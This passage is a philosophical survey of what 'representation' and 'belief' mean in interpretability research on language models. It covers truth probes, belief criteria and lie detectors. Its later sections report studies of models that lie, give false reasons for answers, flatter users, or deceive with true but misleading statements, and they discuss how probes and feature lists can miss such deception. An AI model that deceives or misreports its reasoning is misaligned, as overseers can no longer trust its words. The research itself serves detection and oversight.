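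Mark Sprevak developed this idea for neuroscience in *Fictionalism about Neural Representations* (2013). It is meant to avoid the hard problem of explaining content in natural terms while keeping a useful way of talking. But Sprevak thinks it faces two serious objections. The first is that it doesn't avoid the hard problem, and the second is that fictional representations can't provide the explanations that cognitive science needs.

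The second objection is that fictional content can't explain what a real network does. Holmes can't solve a real burglary, and if the plural state doesn't really represent anything, its content can't be why the network wrote "are". A fictionalist might reply that physicists explain the motion of real objects with frictionless planes, which don't exist. But physicists can say how a real plane differs from a frictionless one and roughly how much error that introduces. A fictionalist would likewise have to say which real facts about the network the fiction approximates. That leads back to the first objection, because an account of those facts would already be most of a theory of content.

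Fictionalists about the mind face the charge of "cognitive collapse". Pretending is itself a mental state with content, so it seems that not all mental content can be fictional. In *Fictionalism and intentionality*, Toon argues that mental fictionalism can escape this charge. A fictionalist about neural networks doesn't need this defense, because the researchers do the pretending, and she can accept that their thoughts really are about things.

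According to a review from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, Egan thinks that vehicles really exist and have mathematical content, so she isn't a fictionalist. She denies that they inherently have content about the outside world.

### Justifying the words by their usefulness

Rosa Cao, a philosopher at Stanford, justifies talk of representation by its usefulness to us. Her demanding test, as Yetman quotes it, is that changing a representation should change later behaviour in "intelligible ways relating to the putative content". The plural state passes if switching it changes "is" to "are" and fails if switching it produces gibberish.

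Baker and colleagues, including Cao, think the question whether brains *really* have representations matters much less once we notice how many notions of representation are useful. They contrast it with the question whether an animal is really in pain, where a lot depends on a single property. They still think it is a real question whether a brain has the particular structure that a theory attributes to it.

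One worry is that useful descriptions can be false. Astronomers made good predictions for centuries while placing the Earth at the centre of the universe. A second worry is that it matters who the description is useful to. Baker and colleagues mention that a security system could use recordings of someone's brain activity as a signature, ignoring whatever the activity represents in the brain. That use wouldn't tell us what the activity does for the person. Cao's test partly avoids both worries because it requires interventions on the system itself.

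But her test also refers to the state's "putative content". It therefore establishes when researchers are entitled to use words that imply aboutness, but doesn't give them a way to use those words without that implication.

### Dennett's stance and the chess program

Daniel Dennett thought we can treat a system as having beliefs, goals and representations, and see how well this predicts what it does. He called this taking the intentional stance. If the predictions are reliably good, he thought, there is no further question about whether the system really has these states, beyond the pattern that makes the predictions work. Dennett can accept all three premises, since on his view it takes much less for something to be about something than most philosophers suppose.

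The usual objection is that the same behaviour can come from very different mechanisms. Grzankowski describes a study in which Wang and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small an unfinished sentence where John and Mary go to the shops, then John gives some milk to someone whose name is missing. The right answer is "Mary". Wang and colleagues found components that together find the names, discard any name that appears twice and output the one left. Grzankowski thinks this is closer to pattern matching than to linguistic competence, though from the behaviour alone we might credit the model with representing who gives and who receives.

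Dennett can reasonably reply that we should test more sentences. If Mary's name also appears twice, as in "After John and Mary went to the shops, Mary sat down and John gave a bottle of milk to", the procedure as described would discard both names and have nothing to output, while a system that tracked giver and receiver would still choose "Mary". So the stance can distinguish the two descriptions if the predictions cover enough cases.

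A different problem is how to locate the representation. Dennett heard a chess programmer say of a rival program that it thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark is useful, because an opponent who knows this can plan to chase the queen around the board. Yet the program contains no explicit rule to get the queen out early. The habit results from how its many explicit rules and data about other things work together.

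Dennett distinguished explicit representations, which are particular items inside a system, from tacit ones, which are only dispositions of the system. The intentional stance supports saying that a chess program favours early queen moves, but not putting that label on any of its components. Interpretability claims are mostly about components.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, uses this distinction to criticise what he calls the strong feature hypothesis. It combines the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, on which a network represents *everything* as directions, with the assumption that each direction stands for one concept humans can understand in isolation. If both were true, a large enough list of features would completely describe the network. Smith doubts that many researchers would defend this outright,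 but he thinks some research plans depend on it, such as listing all of a model's features and checking that none is dangerous.

One of his objections is that some internal variables may make sense only inside a procedure. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and the counter may not correspond to anything in the program's input or output. A network could have a direction like this, and someone who looked only at the passages that activate it might never work out what it does.

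Smith gives another example from small Pythia models. Several SAE latents seemed to carry a noun's grammatical number within a circuit that handles relative clauses. But the passages that activated them most strongly across the whole dataset suggested more specific labels. He concludes that a latent's meaning depends on its use in the network and needn't be the same everywhere.

His main objection is that not all of a network's knowledge has to be explicit. Suppose a chess player has an internal picture of the board and an internal statement of how knights move. Something still has to apply the statement to the picture. If that also required an explicit rule, applying that rule would require another, and so on. At some point the system must be disposed to do the right thing without following an explicit rule.

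Suppose AlphaZero, a chess program that searches through possible continuations, chooses one move over another because a deep search gave the first a better expected result. A researcher might find the program's estimate of how good each position is, but there may be no single state that contains the reasons for its choice.

These examples show that tacit knowledge is possible, but not that language models have a lot of it. AlphaZero uses an explicit search, and Smith says he would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights. Still, the possibility is enough to undermine the safety plan. If a tendency to deceive users were like the queen habit, a complete list of features could contain nothing labelled "deception". Finding such a feature would still be informative, but failing to find one would be much weaker evidence about whether the model tends to deceive.

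If we say that a network recognises Arabic because it has an Arabic feature, we explain how the network stores the result but not how it arrives at it. Smith points out that the same label could apply to a detector for the letters of the Arabic alphabet and to one that is also sensitive to Arabic grammar.

### Rewriting a claim in causal terms

Some scientists would rather drop the word "representation". *What are we talking about?*, an essay in The Transmitter by 16 researchers including Cao, Dennett and Sprevak, gives a case where dropping it seems harmless. A central pattern generator is a neural circuit that can drive walking without explicitly representing a leg. Favela and Machery add that neuroscientists already have tools for describing how brain activity changes over time without mentioning representations, though they think giving up the concept could have significant drawbacks.

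Li and colleagues' claim about Othello-GPT makes a good test. According to Grzankowski, they describe the network as having an "emergent world representation" of the board. Let x be a transcript of moves, h(x) the activation vector that the network computes from it, and b(x) the position that follows from x under the rules of Othello. Without "represents" or "feature for", the claim becomes:

- For nearly all new transcripts, a small classifier applied to h(x) outputs b(x).
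- If someone changes h(x) so that the classifier outputs a slightly different position b′, the network's predictions change to moves that are legal in b′.

Here b is only a function that turns lists of moves into lists of 64 values. Neither statement says that h(x) stands for anything.

The rewritten claim still explains success quite well. The network predicts legal moves because its predictions depend on h(x) in roughly the way that legal moves depend on the position. Yetman gives a reason to expect a greater loss of explanatory power, using Shea's example of a squirrel that can reach a bird feeder from many starting points. A purely physical explanation would need a separate account of each route, whereas an explanation in terms of the squirrel's goal covers them all. This objection applies to describing a network neuron by neuron, but the rewritten claim covers all transcripts at once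 because b does.

The rewritten claim accounts less well for error. Suppose the network predicts an illegal move, the classifier's output differs from b(x), and changing h(x) to remove the difference makes the prediction legal. The claim can include all of this, but not that h(x) was *wrong*. Some other function would match the classifier's output on every transcript, including this one, and nothing in the claim makes b the standard instead. An engineer who wants legal moves can supply that standard herself. She then has everything she needs to fix the network, but the mistake is only the network's failure to do what she wanted.

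The biggest loss is in generalisation to new tasks. If the network represents the position, we'd expect it to use the same states when retrained to identify which player has more discs. The rewritten claim doesn't predict this, because it mentions only next moves. It also gives us no easy way to say what the network has in common with a person who plays Othello blindfold, whose brain presumably stores the position very differently. A researcher could add a statement for each new task and system, but would have to test each one separately.

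Restating the claim in causal terms helps someone who worries that interpretability papers claim too much. The word "represents" suggests predictions that nobody has checked, and the causal version makes it obvious which ones those are.

### Different senses for different projects

Perhaps researchers don't have to choose one sense of "representation". Baker and colleagues are pluralists who think that different research projects need different notions of representation, and that many apparent disagreements are between people using different notions. The essay in The Transmitter recommends cataloguing the senses so that scientists can say which one they mean.

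Baker and colleagues also ran an informal poll at a 2024 neuroscience conference. They asked visitors to their poster whether they thought of representations as information, usable information or information the system uses, and which of these notions they relied on when publishing. The answers varied, but nobody reported using a more demanding notion when publishing than when thinking. The sample was small and limited to people who had stopped at a poster about representation. Still, the answers suggest how misunderstandings could arise. An author may publish evidence of a correlation while thinking of something the brain uses, and choose a word that fits both.

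Pluralism describes the practice well and explains why an engineer who compresses activations doesn't need a theory of content. It doesn't help with disagreements within a single project. Two researchers who both want to know why the network wrote "The key to the cabinets are", and who agree about every probe and intervention, can still disagree about whether the state misrepresented the subject or correctly represented the nearest noun. Both are using "represents" in the same sense, the one that has correctness conditions.

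## From representing a fact to believing it

A researcher who says that an internal state misrepresented "key" as plural is describing the state in intentional terms, but isn't claiming that the network believed anything. Similarly, a fuel gauge stuck at "full" misrepresents an empty tank, but we don't conclude that the car believes it has fuel.

A follower of Brentano could reply that a mind is still involved, because the gauge's aboutness comes from the people who made it. But that is a theory about where aboutness comes from, which isn't part of the notion itself. If every intentional state turned out to depend on a mind, that would be a discovery, like the discovery that animals with hearts also have kidneys.

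Even people can represent something without believing it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length end in arrowheads that point opposite ways, and one line still looks longer to someone who has measured both. Her visual system represents the lines as unequal, but she doesn't believe they are.

### Probes for truth

This difference is easy to overlook when the property that a state represents is truth, because a state that marks a sentence as true sounds more like a belief than one that marks a noun as plural. Azaria and Mitchell, for example, called their 2023 paper *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*.

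Researchers collected 6,084 statements on six topics, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat", and recorded a language model's activations for each. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes how they trained a small network to judge from these activations whether a statement was true, using five topics at a time and testing it on the sixth. Its accuracy was 71%, according to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024). When they asked the model itself whether each statement was true, with five examples in the prompt, the accuracy was 53%.

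This gap could mean that the model knows more than its answers reveal, or that its activations contain information the network doesn't use. Harding's use criterion wouldn't count unused information as representation. A liar, by contrast, does use what they know, since someone who knows where the money is can send the police somewhere else. The model also had no opportunity to lie, because it was reading these statements, not making them.

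Burns and colleagues tried to find truth without any labels, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They relied on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They answered each question both "Yes" and "No" to get two opposite statements, and trained a probe to give them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. The probe minimises the average of

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

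The first term of the loss penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises probabilities near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01. The probes were often more than 80% accurate, and slightly more accurate than the models' own answers.

### Levinstein and Herrmann's tests

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt both methods with the 60-layer LLaMA 30b. Azaria and Mitchell's statements contained hardly any negations, so Levinstein and Herrmann wrote some, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and tested two sets of probes on them. They trained the first set on the affirmative statements from other topics. They trained the second on those same statements, the affirmative versions of the test statements, and about 550 negations on a different topic.

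| Topic and layer | Accuracy on affirmative statements | On negations, after affirmative training | On negations, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, layer 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Facts, layer 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Facts, layer 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| Companies, layer 60 | 72.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |
| Companies, layer 56 | 76.6% | 46.0% | 62.9% |
| Companies, layer 52 | 74.2% | 43.1% | 59.6% |

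About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score 50%. A probe that ignored the word "not" would be right about a negation exactly when it was wrong about the original, which would give roughly 18% for facts and 26% for companies. After training on affirmative statements, five of the six scores fell between those figures and 50%. Extra training raised every score above 50%, but none above 62.9%. The probes detected something that correlated with truth in the training sentences but not in general.

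The probes trained by the method of Burns and colleagues did no better. Their accuracy ranged from 50% to 57%, although their loss was very low. On the last layer, they gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035. They had learned to detect the word "not", which minimizes the loss regardless of which statements are true.

Levinstein and Herrmann don't think better data would solve the whole problem. Researchers can label only statements whose truth is settled, and nearly all of those are also commonly believed and easy to check online. A probe for "true and commonly believed" would get nearly the same scores as a probe for truth. Logical consistency can't separate them either, because the probabilities that a statement is and isn't "true and commonly believed" also add up to 1.

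They add an example about use, in which your uncle is reliably wrong about share prices. You could make excellent forecasts by reversing everything he says, but your forecasts wouldn't be his beliefs, because he acts on his own predictions. Similarly, a probe can extract accurate probabilities from a network without revealing what the network takes to be true.

### Marks and Tegmark's response

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) responded with cleaner data. They wrote simple statements, some of them negated, about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models they tested, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish translations.

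They also checked whether the probes had merely learned which text is probable. Probable negated statements are often false. For example, the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France. Probes trained to separate probable from improbable text did worse than chance at telling true statements of this kind from false ones.

Next, they took the direction from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones, added it to the model's activations while it read a false statement, and asked the model whether the statement was true. They scored the effect from 0 (no change) to 1 (the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as true ones). For example, if the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" were normally −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, a rise from −0.8 to 0.56 would score 1.36/1.6, or 0.85. They got a score of 0.85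 in the 13-billion-weight model with a direction learned from statements about cities and their negations. Subtracting the direction while the model read true statements, to make it label them "FALSE", scored 0.97.

This is much stronger evidence than Azaria and Mitchell had, but it doesn't single out truth. The direction for probable text scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same model, even though it was bad at classifying statements as true or false. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because truth and probability are closely correlated in the Spanish translations they used for this test. They also accept that they can't distinguish truth from common belief.

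Their paper is motivated by wanting to determine whether a model *believes* a statement, but it concludes that large models linearly *represent* the truth of statements. This more modest wording fits the experiments better.

### Four conditions for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria for counting a representation of truth as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

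*Accuracy* means that what a probe reads from the state is mostly true on questions where we'd expect the model to be right. It corresponds to Harding's information criterion, but we require it because true beliefs should help explain the model's success. Someone interpreting an unknown language likewise starts by assuming its speakers are right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. We can't test accuracy on many of the questions that interest us most, such as whether multivitamins help most people.

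Representation doesn't require *coherence*. The plural state can function without being consistent with any other state. But a system that is confident that Paris is in France should doubt that Paris isn't in France, and its confidence shouldn't drop when someone rephrases the sentence. Researchers can test for coherence without knowing the right answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent system can't be confident both that it is even and that it is odd.

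*Uniformity* means that the same decoding method works across subjects, from cities to arithmetic. Herrmann and Levinstein describe this as a pragmatic requirement, and the evidence for it is mixed. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, cite Bürger and colleagues, who found two truth directions, one general and one that depends on whether a sentence is negated. A network that tracked truth one way for cities and another for numbers might still have beliefs about both. Uniformity therefore seems necessary for finding beliefs with a probe but not for having them.

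*Use* means that the network relies on the state as a person relies on a belief. If a researcher pushes the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, the model might recommend taking a newspaper out in the rain. This is harder to test than the use of grammatical number, where changing "people" from plural to singular should make "is" more probable, because a belief's effect on behavior depends on the person's other beliefs and desires. For example, an honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from knowing the truth but would write different things.

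Herrmann and Levinstein leave out Harding's misrepresentation criterion because a state that marks statements as true or false can obviously mark one wrongly. Coherence and the wide range of uses mainly distinguish belief from representation. These criteria don't settle whether a system could have beliefs without an internal state that marks statements as true or false. Decision theorists often infer beliefs from preferences alone, and Dennett's intentional stance doesn't require a separate internal state for each belief.

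### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

The four conditions concern belief, which is only one propositional attitude. Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers should look for the others too, and that finding concepts isn't enough.

Suppose a chatbot is planning someone's trip to San Francisco, and its Golden Gate Bridge latent is active. This suggests that the *concept* of the bridge is active, but doesn't show whether the network represents the bridge as open or closed. Similarly, in Chalmers's example, if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". "The bridge is closed" is a *proposition*, which can be true or false. Even if the network represents that proposition, it might believe it, want it to be true, or only be supposing it in order to plan an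 alternative route. These different *attitudes* to the same proposition would lead to different behaviour.

Some features may not be concepts. Anthropic's researchers found a latent that is active when Claude flatters someone. But a person can flatter without having the concept of flattery, so the latent might mark a disposition of the model rather than something the model represents.

Chalmers avoids the dispute over whether AI systems have minds by defining "generalized" attitudes that don't require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of reaching 70. So even talk of goals can be intentional without being mental. Finding generalized attitudes in a network is no evidence that it believes or wants anything in the ordinary sense. Chalmers treats the search for ordinary beliefs and desires as a separate project.

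### Turning activations into sentences

His long-term aim is "thought logging", a running list of a system's attitudes, with entries such as "Goal: I win this game of chess". Several existing methods produce something like sentences, and they assign content in different ways.

Feng and colleagues gave models short texts about where people live. One probe detected names, another detected countries, and a third matched names to countries. Together, they could output propositions such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). The content of these propositions comes from the labels the researchers used in training, and the researchers can check it against the facts of the made-up world. But at most this shows that the network represents what the text says, which it could do without believing the text, as a reader does with a novel.

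Meng and colleagues located activations that affect whether a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and adjusted the weights there so that it wrote "Rome" instead. Here the content of the representation comes from the model's output. The edited model also advised flying to Rome to see the tower, which looks like a changed belief. But, as Chalmers notes, it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed that the tower was in Rome could make that connection, so the edit changed something less coherent than a belief.

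Models that reason in writing before they answer produce English sentences that need no decoding. But these sentences can misdescribe what happened inside the model. Chalmers cites work by Turpin and colleagues in which models often gave false reasons for their answers.

Researchers can also train a second language model to describe the first one's activations in ordinary English, so that nobody has to list the propositions in advance. The content of the descriptions then depends on the examples the second model was trained on. Because it is good at writing plausible sentences, it might detect only that a passage concerns invoices and a business partner, and still write "The model suspects fraud". Researchers would need to compare its descriptions with guesses based on the prompt alone, and to check that changing the activations changes the first model's behaviour to match. Even then, saying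 that the model "suspects" fraud goes further than saying that it represents fraud. The state would be closer to a belief if the first model could also report it and reason from it, because the state would then have many uses instead of one.

### Whether attitudes need behavioural evidence

Friedman and Duede think researchers can't identify a model's attitudes by looking inside it unless they also study its behaviour in many settings. Their main example is the difference between belief and acceptance. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent for the trial, and reason from it consistently, without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. A state of acceptance could meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions, and a typical truth probe wouldn't distinguish it from belief.

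This is a good objection to training one probe on one list of statements. It is less convincing against probes in general, since a researcher could record activations while varying the stakes and the evidence. Friedman and Duede don't rule that out, but they point out that designing such a dataset would be a research project in itself. They want to use behavioural tests alongside internal methods, not instead of them.

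Levinstein and Herrmann's reason for looking inside a language model, rather than at its behaviour, was that its only behaviour is producing text. This was fair in 2023, but people now also use these models as agents that operate software over many steps, so there is much more behaviour to observe.

Recent tests of lie detectors suggest that behavioural evidence is hard to avoid. Testing a detector requires models that verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. For *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 such models and checked for the hidden belief in their written reasoning and on tasks outside their training. When a prompt told the model to lie, detectors that read activations worked better on more capable models, but all of them did much worse on the 13 trained models. Only a detector that read the written reasoning remained strong, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (0.5 is chance),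 partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up in that reasoning. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

A detector for falsehoods may also miss deception that involves no false statement. A child asked whether she ate the biscuits, for example, can answer "I had an apple", which is true but misleading. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models reliably deceive in this way. To detect this from a model's internals, a researcher would have to find what the model is trying to make the listener believe, which is an intention rather than a belief about the topic.

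When a model plays a character, a probe might track the model's beliefs or the character's. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods, particularly when the comparison was between right and wrong answers from the same character. These failures are compatible with two explanations. The model might keep its own beliefs, as an actor does, while the probe tracks the character's. Or the model might have no settled beliefs apart from the character's.
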